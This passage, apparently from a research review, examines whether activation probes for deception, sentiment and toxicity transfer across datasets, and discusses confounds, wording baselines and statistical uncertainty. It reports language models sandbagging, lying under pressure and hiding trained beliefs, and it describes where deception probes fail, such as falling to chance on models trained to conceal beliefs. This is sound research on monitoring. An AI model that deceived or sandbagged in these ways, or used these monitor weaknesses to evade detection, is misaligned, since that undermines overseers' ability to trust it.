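- Apollo trained on paired instructions. The small-model probes trained on one of the three test scenarios, with all its peculiarities of format.
- Apollo's 70B model produced the responses itself. The small models only read those responses, so the labels describe what a different model believed and did.
- Apollo left the reasoning before an answer out of the score, while the small-model test averaged over the entire response.

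Kirch, Dower and colleagues found in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026) that training probes on text the model did not write can reduce their performance. They tested probes for eight language-model behaviours, and the deception probes lost the most AUROC when the domain changed. General weaknesses of linear probes cannot fully explain this result, because they would affect all eight behaviours.

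The sandbagging dataset also has a strong confound. Its questions come from MMLU and from WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, and the model mostly sandbagged on WMDP. Predicting sandbagging from a question's source alone gives an AUROC of 0.946. Even the 1-billion-parameter model reached at least 0.99 on unseen sandbagging examples, which is easier to explain by a shortcut like this one than by the model understanding another model's deception.

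### Which tokens to average

A follow-up by the same researcher tested whether the reversal depended on which tokens the probe used. Role-playing responses are free dialogue, while sandbagging responses consist of reasoning, tags and a multiple-choice answer, so averaging over the whole response mixes very different material. The researcher trained two probes on role-playing responses, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One averaged hidden states over the whole response and the other over its last four tokens. Each probe scored 912 sandbagging responses, first as Apollo had released them and then shortened to a single sentence giving only the chosen answer.

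| Tokens averaged | Original responses | One-sentence versions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

On the original responses, changing the tokens alone turned a strong reversal into a score slightly above chance. Rewriting the responses raised one probe's score by 0.207 and lowered the other's by 0.192. The 95% interval for the difference between these two changes is 0.35 to 0.45, so random variation in which test examples were chosen does not explain the difference.

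The experiment does not identify the cause of the reversal, because the short sentence removes both the format and the reasoning on which the label was based. On Gemma-2-9B, rewriting the responses hardly changed the whole-response score. Still, 0.221 is hard to interpret as a fact about how the model represents deception, since another reasonable choice of tokens gives 0.577.

### Different instructions for different lies

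If deception takes several forms, a probe trained for the right form should beat a general one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B-it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, keeping Apollo's method but changing the pair of instructions. They had Claude write pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, evasion, concealment and forgery. The concealment pair contrasts an instruction to be open about the basis for claims with one to leave out relevant context. Other pairs varied only the phrasing of a general instruction to be honest or dishonest.

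Across 2,000 probes, the pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the facts used in training 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varies, and Natarajan and colleagues compared dozens of instructions but only three layers on Gemma.

They then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses:

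| Probe | How they chose it | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's instructions | Fixed in advance | 0.689 |
| Best average probe | Best on 50 examples from each of three target datasets | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset | Best on that dataset's own test labels | 0.797 |

Probes trained directly on a target dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

The best average probe is the fairest estimate of what one general probe can do, though its score does not come entirely from unseen datasets. Natarajan and colleagues selected it using 150 examples from AI Liar, Convincing Game and Instructed Deception, which are three of the ten targets. They did not reuse those examples for evaluation. However, they list AI Liar with 54 examples, so unless that count excludes the 50 used for selection, only four were left to test on.

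The 0.797 is an oracle result, which uses the highest of 16 noisy scores on each dataset. That score is usually too high, especially on datasets with only 125 or 200 examples. To see how much was luck, Natarajan and colleagues repeatedly chose the best probe on half of a dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the best instruction does seem to depend on the dataset. On artificial test sets, each written for one kind of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in only 8 of 16 cases. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies also scored the same responses very similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. The evidence therefore better supports a handful of distinguishable kinds of deception than 16.

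The largest gain was on a part of MASK where the model is pressured to deny well-known facts. The probe with Apollo's instructions scored 0.374 there, and the probe with instructions about giving convenient answers scored 0.697. In one example, the probe with Apollo's instructions flags a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may flag truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, its output depends more on the instruction than on whether the answer is true, as its training data would encourage.

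### Lies and honest answers in the same words

Probes can transfer poorly even on a large model. Al Zami and colleagues tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five *Liars' Bench* datasets and one set of instruction pairs. Logistic regression probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the other five, and 6 of the 30 transfer cells were below 0.5.

Changing the layer can reverse a probe's result on a single dataset. The table compares two probes trained the same way on instruction pairs, one from *Liars' Bench* at layer 20 and one from Al Zami and colleagues at layer 40.

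| Target dataset | What the model lies about | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | A fact about itself, because the prompt tells it to | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | Facts about the world, because the prompt tells it to | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | Its reasons for a trade | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
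| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |

The wording of the replies can account for most of the apparent improvement from 0.12 to 0.94. In the knowledge-report dataset, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. Scoring denials as lies gives an AUROC of 0.916, and scoring them as honest gives 0.084. A probe could therefore go from 0.12 to 0.94 by scoring denials high instead of low. At layer 40, even random directions can reach 0.926 on this dataset.

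Al Zami and colleagues therefore also scored the replies that deny knowledge separately, and the layer-40 probe's AUROC on these was 0.593. On the 190 replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", 78 of them lies, it was 0.779, slightly above 0.733, the top of the range for random directions. The probe seems to detect something besides the words, but much less than 0.94 suggests. Some of what it detects could be differences between the questions, since the lies and the honest denials answer different ones.

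Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a similar reversal on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Five types of probe that read the reply, linear and non-linear, all scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on the knowledge-report dataset at both layers tested. A probe trained on half of that dataset scored at least 0.94 on the other half. This suggests that the hidden states contain the label but the transferred probes use the wrong direction. The scores are not directly comparable, though, because the probe trained on the dataset read the model's state after a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive. That probe could also have learned to recognize denials.

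### Several kinds of deception, or poor probes and data

Poor transfer could mean that models represent different kinds of deception differently, so no single probe can detect them all. It could also mean that a shared signal exists but narrow training data, confounded test sets and unlucky choices of layer or token hide it.

There are good reasons to expect several kinds of deception. Smith and colleagues point out that a probe can transfer only if some internal mechanism is active whenever a model deceives, and such a mechanism may not exist. A model that has learned to give a wrong answer after a trigger word may be acting by reflex, while a model that plans what to hide from its overseer does something more complex. The results of Natarajan and colleagues fit this view, although different instructions could also suit different datasets because of differences in format.

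For lies that the prompt elicits, the evidence points more towards the training data as the cause of poor transfer. When Al Zami and colleagues trained on five datasets together and tested on the sixth, mean AUROC rose from 0.732 to 0.850. Without the knowledge-report dataset, it rose from 0.758 to 0.915. This is better evidence for a shared signal than Ying and colleagues' result, because they trained their probe on all their datasets, including the one they tested it on. Al Zami and colleagues' datasets might still share a confound, such as an instruction to lie, that would be missing when a model lies unprompted.

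Lies that come from a model's training are the strongest case for a real difference, but they are hard to label. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say so automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models trained to hide something and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they deny. They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One model reasons that the user is female, chooses French word endings to match, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

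On prompted lies, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) was between 0.81 and 0.85 for the detectors that do not read the reasoning. On the 13 trained models, Apollo's type of probe fell to about 0.5, which is chance, while a new probe that reads the model's state after the question "Did you lie?" scored 0.65. Mislabelled beliefs are unlikely to explain the drop, since the reasoning confirms what the models believed. However, balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, so shifted scores may account for part of the drop. All 13 models also derive from two closely related Qwen models.

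Separating the two explanations for prompted lies would require datasets that differ only in the reason for lying. In the matrices above, the questions, the format and the length of the replies change along with the kind of lie. A test set by Cooney and colleagues comes close, combining one pool of trivia questions with 64 prompts that induce lies through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. A transfer matrix with one row and column for each kind of prompt would show how much transfer drops when only the reason for lying changes.

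## What transfer tests found for sentiment and toxicity probes

Whether a review is positive or a comment is toxic depends on the reader's judgement, and researchers turn those judgements into labels in different ways. A low transfer score can therefore mean that the probe failed on unfamiliar texts, or that the target dataset's annotators followed a different rule than the training dataset's annotators did.

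### What changes between datasets

Sentiment datasets differ in subject, length, style and labeling method. The word "unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering. Some datasets consist of single sentences, while a product review can run to several paragraphs and list good points before bad ones. Sarcasm is common on social media. Researchers who collect product reviews often use the reviewer's star rating as the label, so a review that praises a kettle but complains about late delivery may count as negative. Other researchers pay annotators to label the texts or infer labels from the emoticons in tweets.

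Toxicity datasets differ in platform, the groups mentioned and the amount of swearing. *DAPI* (2025) describes toxicity probes trained on Jigsaw, a dataset of Wikipedia comments. Obscenity makes up about 47% of its category labels, insults 43% and attacks on someone's identity only 8%. *ToxiGen* (2022) presents over 274,000 sentences that a language model wrote about 13 minority groups. Its toxic sentences mostly express prejudice without slurs or swearing. A probe that mainly detects swearing could do well on Jigsaw and badly on ToxiGen, even if annotators agreed on every example in both.

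### Different texts or a different rule

In that example, the texts change but the correct label for any given text stays the same. This is called covariate shift, a change in $P(x)$, where $x$ is the text. In concept shift, the same text gets a different label because the label is defined differently, so $P(y \mid x)$ changes, where $y$ is the label. Concept shift lowers the transfer score even for a probe that predicts the original labels perfectly.

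Suppose two teams label the same 1,000 comments. Team A counts both swearing and attacks on people as toxic and finds 300 toxic comments. Team B counts only the attacks and finds 150, all of them among team A's 300. The teams disagree on 150 comments, so a probe that reproduces team A's labels perfectly has 85% accuracy on team B's, even though the texts and hidden states are identical.

The teams could also disagree in both directions. Suppose each team labels 300 comments toxic, including 75 that the other team does not. The table is for a hypothetical probe that gives one score to every comment team A calls toxic and a lower score to all the others. A tie counts as half a win.

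| Disagreement | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 toxic only for A | 100% | 85% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 75 toxic only for A, 75 only for B | 100% | 85% | 1.00 | 0.82 |

A real probe gives graded scores. In the first case, a probe that ranked attacks above mere swearing would have an AUROC of 1.00 on both sets of labels, and only its threshold would need to change. In the second case, a ranking that fits team A's labels would reach an AUROC of at most 0.97 on team B's.

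Researchers can measure how much of a real drop comes from the label by relabeling a sample of the target dataset with the training dataset's labeling rule. The texts stay the same, so any difference between the probe's scores on the old and new labels comes from the change in rule.

Even within one dataset, papers can use different rules for labeling a comment as toxic. According to *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024), up to 10 annotators judged each comment in Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, and a comment's toxicity score is the share of annotators who called it toxic. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.5, which labels 8% of the comments as toxic. *Building a Domain-specific Guardrail Model in Production* (2024) instead counts a comment as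 toxic if it has at least one of several kinds of toxicity, such as a threat or an identity attack.

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* also describes a transfer test from Civil Comments to HateXplain, a set of social-media posts. In HateXplain, a post counts as positive only if most annotators labelled it as hate speech, so a post that is only offensive is negative. This rule is narrower than the one for Civil Comments, yet 30.9% of the test posts are positive, which suggests that the texts also differ greatly. A transfer score between these datasets therefore reflects both the change in labelling rule and the change in text.

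Sometimes the labels come from another classifier. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) had a model respond to Civil Comments prompts and used an existing toxicity classifier to label the responses. A probe with a perfect score on such data also reproduces the classifier's mistakes.

### Sentiment in reviews, tweets and fiction

Full transfer matrices are much rarer for sentiment and toxicity probes than for truth probes. Most of the evidence comes from single pairs of datasets or from controlled changes to the texts. A later section covers the part of this evidence that tests specific confounds in Amazon reviews and Civil Comments.

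An early test appears in the work of Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They found sentiment directions using templated reviews of the form "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb]ed it" and tested them on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains 10,662 one-sentence film reviews. They measured whether the model uses a direction, rather than how often a probe is right. To do this, they took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment, replaced the part of one text's hidden states along the direction with the other's, and counted how often the model's own verdict flipped. The results are for Pythia-1.4b:

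| How they found the direction | Verdicts flipped on templates | Verdicts flipped on SST |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Search for the direction that most affects the output | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The drop may occur because the model also represents a natural sentence's sentiment along other directions, so the first two directions could still classify natural reviews well. In another test, Tigges and colleagues used SST reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly. When they deleted the direction found by the search from every token at every layer, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Deleting random directions changed it by less than 1%. A direction found in simple templates therefore affects how the model classifies natural reviews. But both datasets are about films, so these tests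 provide little evidence about transfer to other subjects.

*Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Tsou, Vargas and colleagues, 2023) measured accuracy across the two parts of Sentiment140, a collection of tweets. The large part has 1.6 million tweets labelled using emoticons, which the dataset's creators then removed from the text. The small part has 359 hand-labelled tweets about selected subjects. A linear probe on GPT-2, trained on 20,000 tweets from the large part, reached 76.4% accuracy on unseen tweets of the same kind and 78.7% on the hand-labelled ones.

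On the hand-labelled tweets, the transferred probe was about 8 points worse than a probe trained on 300 of those tweets, which reached 86.3% on the remaining 59, averaged over 50 random splits. Transfer doesn't seem to lower accuracy here because the hand-labelled tweets are easier.

The texts differ enough between the two parts that another linear probe identified which part a tweet came from 91% of the time. The labels also differ. For example, the tweet "Just another SARS is coming" counts as positive because it originally had a smiley, which was probably sarcastic. Some tweets contain only a username once the emoticon is removed, so identical texts can have opposite labels. Even a perfect sentiment probe would lose accuracy on such examples, which helps to explain the score of 76.4%.

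But the emoticon labels do not explain the whole gap on the hand-labelled tweets. When Tsou and colleagues trained all of GPT-2's weights on 20,000 emoticon-labelled tweets, the model reached 84.1%. The labels are therefore good enough to support a higher score than the probe's 78.7%.

*Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports a full 3×3 transfer matrix. The datasets are Fiction4 (literary texts in English and Danish from 1798 to 1965, including hymns and fairy tales), EmoBank (letters, blogs, newspapers and other genres) and Facebook status updates. In each dataset, people rated how positive the texts were on a numerical scale. Each cell gives the Spearman correlation between these ratings and the scores from a difference-in-means direction, where 1 means both rank the texts in the same order and 0 means no relation.

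| Trained on | Tested on Fiction4 | Tested on EmoBank | Tested on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction4 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| EmoBank | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Facebook | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The diagonal scores were computed on the same sentences used to set the direction, but cross-validation gave nearly the same results (0.66, 0.71 and 0.70). Transfer therefore lowered scores by at most 0.05, despite large differences in genre and period. Koh and colleagues had similarly found that changing the product category did little harm to sentiment classification, though they used fine-tuned classifiers rather than probes.

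The matrix shows results for a small sentence-embedding model, which was trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, so the results may not apply to the hidden states of large language models. The ratings in all three datasets measure the same thing, so the matrix mainly tests transfer between different kinds of text. A simple list of positive and negative words might also transfer well, since many such words keep their meaning across genres.

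Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, studied tone and audience in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events both positively and negatively in each of eight styles, such as formal, casual and child-friendly. They subtracted each negative text's hidden state from its positive counterpart's and averaged the differences to get a shared sentiment direction. On unseen events, the average difference for tones or audiences pointed almost the same way, with median cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98.

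Individual pairs varied much more. The shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical pair's difference. Some of the remainder depended on style, since Du and colleagues could use it to identify tone and audience better than chance. A difference-in-means probe trained only on formal texts would include the part specific to formal language. The shared direction came from all eight styles, so the high cosines don't measure how well such a probe would do on casual texts.

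### Toxicity across languages

Some of the clearest transfer tests for toxicity train a probe on one language and test it on another. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regressions on sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 models, using toxicity data in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian. Training and testing on the same language always worked best, with an F1 score of over 0.99 for English in some settings. Classifiers trained on English did moderately worse on the other languages.

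An F1 score of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a label that depends on judgement, so the English data may contain an easy cue. Translating the inputs also gave moderately lower scores than training on the original language. Language may not be the only cause of the loss, then, although translation can make an insult milder.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a simpler classifier, which labels a text toxic if any of a few selected autoencoder features is active on any token. The best version had an F1 score above 0.90 on English text in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Features selected on English text also worked well in many other languages, especially in the larger model.

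Gallifant and colleagues found that autoencoder features often beat ordinary hidden states, but they combined autoencoder features from all tokens while taking the hidden state from only the last token. That difference could matter for toxicity, since one slur early in a comment may determine the label. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used the last token for both and found that ordinary hidden states usually transferred better across eight shifted test sets. The shifts they describe involve grammar, logical entailment, translated texts and historical figures, so the results are not evidence about sentiment or toxicity.

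None of these results shows how well a probe trained on Civil Comments would do on ToxiGen. *ToxiGen* reports that fine-tuning existing hate-speech classifiers on its machine-written sentences improved their performance on three human-written datasets. Those classifiers are not probes, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The improvement suggests that machine-written and human-written toxicity have something in common, but it does not suggest that a fixed model represents both along one direction.

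### Probes validated on one dataset

Many papers still test sentiment and toxicity probes only on held-out examples from their training dataset. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained difference-in-means probes on SST-2, a two-class version of SST, and on ParaDetox, which pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites. Using 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for validation, they reported accuracies on Gemma-2-2B of 80.1% for sentiment and 90.0% for toxicity.

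Palit and colleagues also traced which of the model's internal features contribute to the probes' scores. The most informative sentiment feature was active in 87 of 100 cases, about equally on positive and negative reviews. They suggest that it detects the domain rather than the sentiment. Such a feature cannot separate positive from negative reviews within SST-2. But if it were inactive on tweets, all the scores would shift together, and the threshold set on SST-2 might no longer work.

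Two first-layer features provided most of the signal for toxicity. One responds to insults about people's intelligence or sanity, and the other to strong swearing and slurs. Palit and colleagues argue that the paired sentences isolate harmful intent because both versions have the same topic. However, the polite rewrites also remove offensive words, so vocabulary can still predict the label. A test on ToxiGen would show whether the probe detects toxicity without those words.

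Some tests described as "out-of-distribution" use only one dataset. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, added artificial shortcuts to SST-2 and used SST-2 without them as the out-of-distribution set for fine-tuned sentiment classifiers. This tests whether the classifiers rely on the added shortcuts, but not whether they transfer to other kinds of text.

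A random split can also limit conclusions about the model itself. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a 1-billion-parameter model trained on filtered web text with one also trained on posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for offensive content. They trained probes on the output of every attention head, using four-fifths of 8,960 ToxiGen texts, and tested them on the rest. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher for the model trained on 4chan posts (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18). Li and colleagues conclude that this model represents toxicity better.

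The difference is statistically clear, but it might apply only to the kind of prejudice in ToxiGen. Li and colleagues also trained probes on Jigsaw and used them to find the 50 words closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 11 of these words were toxic for the model trained with 4chan, compared with 6 for the other. Scoring the ToxiGen probes on Jigsaw, and the Jigsaw probes on ToxiGen, would test more directly whether the advantage extends beyond one dataset.

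## How the choice of test sets changes the conclusion

Bao and colleagues concluded that truth probes generalize from simple statements to question answering, while Azizian and colleagues found large drops in performance between tasks. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of test sets. The same probe can look general or narrow depending on whether the test sets share a template with the training data, whether their wording gives away the label, and which datasets are included in the average.

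### Targets that share the training template

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained logistic regression probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to tell lies from honest answers, using 12 facts in each of three domains (geography, science and history). Each probe was trained on one domain and tested on the other two. All six transfer AUROCs were 1.000.

Every lie came after a prompt that invited the model to play a fiction game, and every honest answer came after a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the fiction game would also score 1.000 in every cell. Nyoma warns that the probe may have learned this difference between the prompts rather than anything about deception. The matrix does show that the probe detects something that doesn't depend on the topic.

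Nyoma also changed the format to a "bluff game", in which the prompt instructs the model to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other averaged 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. These probes used a different input, the similarity of each hidden state to those of 48 fixed prompts, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 1.000. The fairest comparison is between the cross-family averages, which were 0.933 with the same format and 0.821 with a different one. Even the lower score doesn't show that the probe detects lying, because the prompts in both formats request a falsehood and the probe may detect that request.

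Rewording prompts is a useful test only if it changes the feature the probe relies on. Devbunova also rewrote ordinary user prompts in a formal academic tone, and the probe for test awareness classified almost none of them as tests. If this were the only test set, the probe would look robust, even though it failed on prompts rewritten in benchmark format.

A new template can also leave the task unchanged. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had Gemma-2-9B work out a bit from two quantities and a rule, such as "The overflow bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". A probe trained on two templates and tested on two others reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 on, so the probe is unlikely to have relied on the template. But all four templates require the same comparison, as Jayabahu points out, so the result is not evidence of transfer to other kinds of inference.

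### Targets that the wording gives away

The numbers in Marks and Tegmark's comparisons run from 51 to 99, so a statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is nearly always true. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well classifiers can do from such cues alone. Their only input was which short sequences of words and characters each statement contained. On unseen statements from the same dataset, their accuracy was 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than", but only 0.46 for city locations. A near-perfect probe score is therefore much stronger evidence on the city dataset than on the number datasets.

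The relevant baseline for a transfer test is the transfer floor, which is the score on the target dataset of a classifier that uses only the wording and was trained on the same dataset as the probe. Garg computed transfer floors for four of Marks and Tegmark's tests. The table compares these floors with the accuracies of the difference-in-means probes on two LLaMA-2 models.

| Trained on | Tested on | Transfer floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
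|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| City locations and their negations | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| City locations | Negated city locations | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the wording cues that almost solve the number datasets are useless for translations, so they cannot explain the probes' 0.97. Garg expresses this as a normalized score:

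$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. A statement and enough knowledge of the world determine whether it is true, so Garg sets the ceiling to 1 here. The normalized score is then

$$U = \frac{0.97 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} = \frac{0.48}{0.51} \approx 0.94$$

The probe therefore covers 94% of the gap between the wording-only score and a perfect score. This normalized score is too low if the true ceiling is below 1, and too high if a better text classifier would raise the floor.

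The choice of text classifier can greatly change the probes' normalized score. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) describes a transfer test from SafeGuard to deepset, two of the malicious-prompt datasets discussed earlier. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.996 on SafeGuard and 0.59 on deepset. One built on a small pretrained text model scored 0.79 on deepset, and probes carried over from another language model scored 0.85. With a ceiling of 1, the probes' normalized score is 0.63 if the word-frequency classifier sets the floor and 0.29 if the pretrained one does. The pretrained classifier uses information beyond the wording, so the second comparison tests whether a much smaller model could do nearly as well as the probes. Garg recommends reporting several floors, each using more information than the last, when there is no single right baseline.

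Text classifiers can score above chance even when the test data come from a different source. Garg also examined conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users of a given age, gender or socioeconomic status. Text classifiers trained on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested on the Llama-2-Chat ones had accuracies of 0.88 for age (chance is 0.25), 0.76 for gender (0.50) and 0.90 for socioeconomic status (0.33). Both models had written clues to the attribute into the conversations. A probe accuracy of 0.88 for age on this transfer test would therefore not show that the probe detects anything beyond the wording.

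Some papers train the text classifier on the target dataset instead. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), such a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 for sentiment, compared with 0.97 for a probe transferred from another model without target labels. This baseline measures how well a classifier trained on the target's labels can predict them from the wording. It is not a transfer floor, because the probe did not have those labels. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) does use a transfer floor, a text classifier trained on the same synthetic data as the probes. That classifier did much worse than the main probe on the evaluation datasets.

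### When the floor is below chance

The normalized score is misleading for the last two rows of the table, because their floors are well below 0.5. From "larger than" to "smaller than", the 70B probe scored 0.55, barely above chance, but its normalized score would be (0.55 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.55, more than half the distance from the floor to 1. Garg therefore leaves out the normalized score in such cases and compares the raw score with both the floor and chance.

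The floor is 0.00 because a large first number goes with true statements in one dataset and false ones in the other. The 13B probe's 0.07 is close to that floor, so the probe may have learned which number is larger instead of whether the statement is true. The 70B probe's 0.55 is far above the floor but close to chance, so that probe neither followed the reversed cue consistently nor detected truth reliably.

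The floor of 0.35 for negated city locations has a different cause. The negated dataset repeats every city-country pair from the original with "not" inserted and the label reversed, so a text classifier that had memorized the pairs got them wrong. A linear text classifier that had learned almost nothing stayed near chance at 0.47. The 13B probe scored 0.75, above both the floor and chance, so it detected something that transferred. The 70B probe scored 0.37, which is not evidence of transfer.

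### A lower score can reflect a lower ceiling

In some target datasets, the inputs contain less information about the label. If annotators assign random labels to 20% of a balanced dataset, even a perfect probe will have an accuracy of only about 90%. A drop from 98% on another dataset to 89% on this one would not mean that the probe had become much worse.

Garg demonstrated this with small transformers that combine the results of several studies of the same effect. To weight the studies correctly, the model has to infer how much the true effect varies between them. The probe predicted the logarithm of the studies' total weight, scored by $R^2$, the share of the variance that it explains. Garg then tested it on noisier studies, which reveal less about how the effect varies. Because Garg had generated the data, the exact floor and ceiling could be calculated:

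| | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Noisier studies | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell by more than a third, but the normalized score rose slightly, so the drop came from the data, not from worse hidden states.

Nobody can calculate the ceiling exactly for natural text, so researchers often use the score of a probe trained on the target dataset itself, as mishajw did. On logic puzzles, a probe trained on those puzzles scored 0.67, and Zhang and colleagues' mathematics probe scored 0.63. Chance was 0.50, so the mathematics probe kept (0.63 − 0.50)/(0.67 − 0.50), or 76%, of the logic puzzle probe's advantage over chance.

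This substitute is narrower because it measures what a probe can decode from one model's hidden states, rather than what can be predicted from the text. A probe trained on the target may also use shortcuts found only in that dataset, which makes the reference too high for a fair test of transfer. If the target has few training examples, the reference may instead be too low, which inflates the normalized score.

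### Averages depend on which datasets are included

*Grounding Probes* (2026) trains hallucination probes on the RAGTruth dataset and tests them on the three parts of another dataset, HaluEval. Across four language models, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summarization. Someone who tested only summarization would therefore conclude that the probes don't transfer well, despite their high scores on question answering. The probes may do worse on dialogue because RAGTruth has none, but this can't explain the low summarization scores, since RAGTruth does include summarization.

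Dropping two datasets from an average can change it substantially. *Latent Undertow* includes seven held-out datasets with both malicious and benign prompts. The linear probe's mean accuracy is 84% without AgentDojo and BIPIA, which are almost entirely malicious, and 58% without SafeGuard and Jailbreak Classification, on which the probe did best.

To estimate this uncertainty, researchers can treat the datasets, rather than the individual examples, as the sample. If the scores on $K$ datasets have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of their mean is

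$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}$$

A spread of 0.25 is at the low end of what *Latent Undertow* found for accuracy across left-out datasets. It gives these results:

| Number of datasets | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | Mean ± 0.31 |
| 29 | 0.05 | Mean ± 0.10 |

With five datasets, a mean accuracy of 0.78 is therefore compatible with a long-run average anywhere from below 0.5 to 1.

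Adding examples to the same datasets hardly improves an estimate of a probe's accuracy on new datasets. *Latent Undertow* tested 168,440 prompts, and treating them as independent would give the linear probe's accuracy a standard error of 0.001, about 50 times too small for a claim about new datasets. The same problem arises in tests of AI agents. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. Treating tasks as the sample gave a standard error of 0.073, while wrongly counting every attempt as a separate task gave 0.025. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) similarly explains that adding tasks to each benchmark averages out differences between tasks but leaves the differences between benchmarks, which only more benchmarks can average out.

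Weighting datasets by size reduces the effective number of datasets in the average. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and equally variable scores, the effective number is $1/\sum_i w_i^2$. For the 29 datasets in *Latent Undertow*, which range from 25 to 15,000 prompts, it is about 18. The paper reports a weighted accuracy because the smallest datasets would add too much noise to a plain average, but even with 25 prompts, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 0.10, much less than the spread between datasets. For predicting accuracy on a new dataset, the plain average is more relevant than the weighted average, which describes this collection of prompts.

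### Why the standard error is still rough

The standard error formula assumes that the datasets are a random sample from some population, but researchers have no list of all possible datasets to draw from. They use datasets that are public, popular and easy to label. If all of these contain short English texts, the standard error does not account for how the probe's scores might differ on long texts in other languages.

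The formula also assumes that the scores are independent. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, point out that positive correlations between tasks make the true variance larger than this assumption implies. If every pair of datasets has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error becomes

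$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}\sqrt{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

If scores on 29 datasets have a standard deviation of 0.25, a correlation of only 0.1 between datasets raises the standard error of the mean score from 0.05 to 0.09. With that correlation, adding more datasets of the same kind could not bring the standard error below about 0.08.

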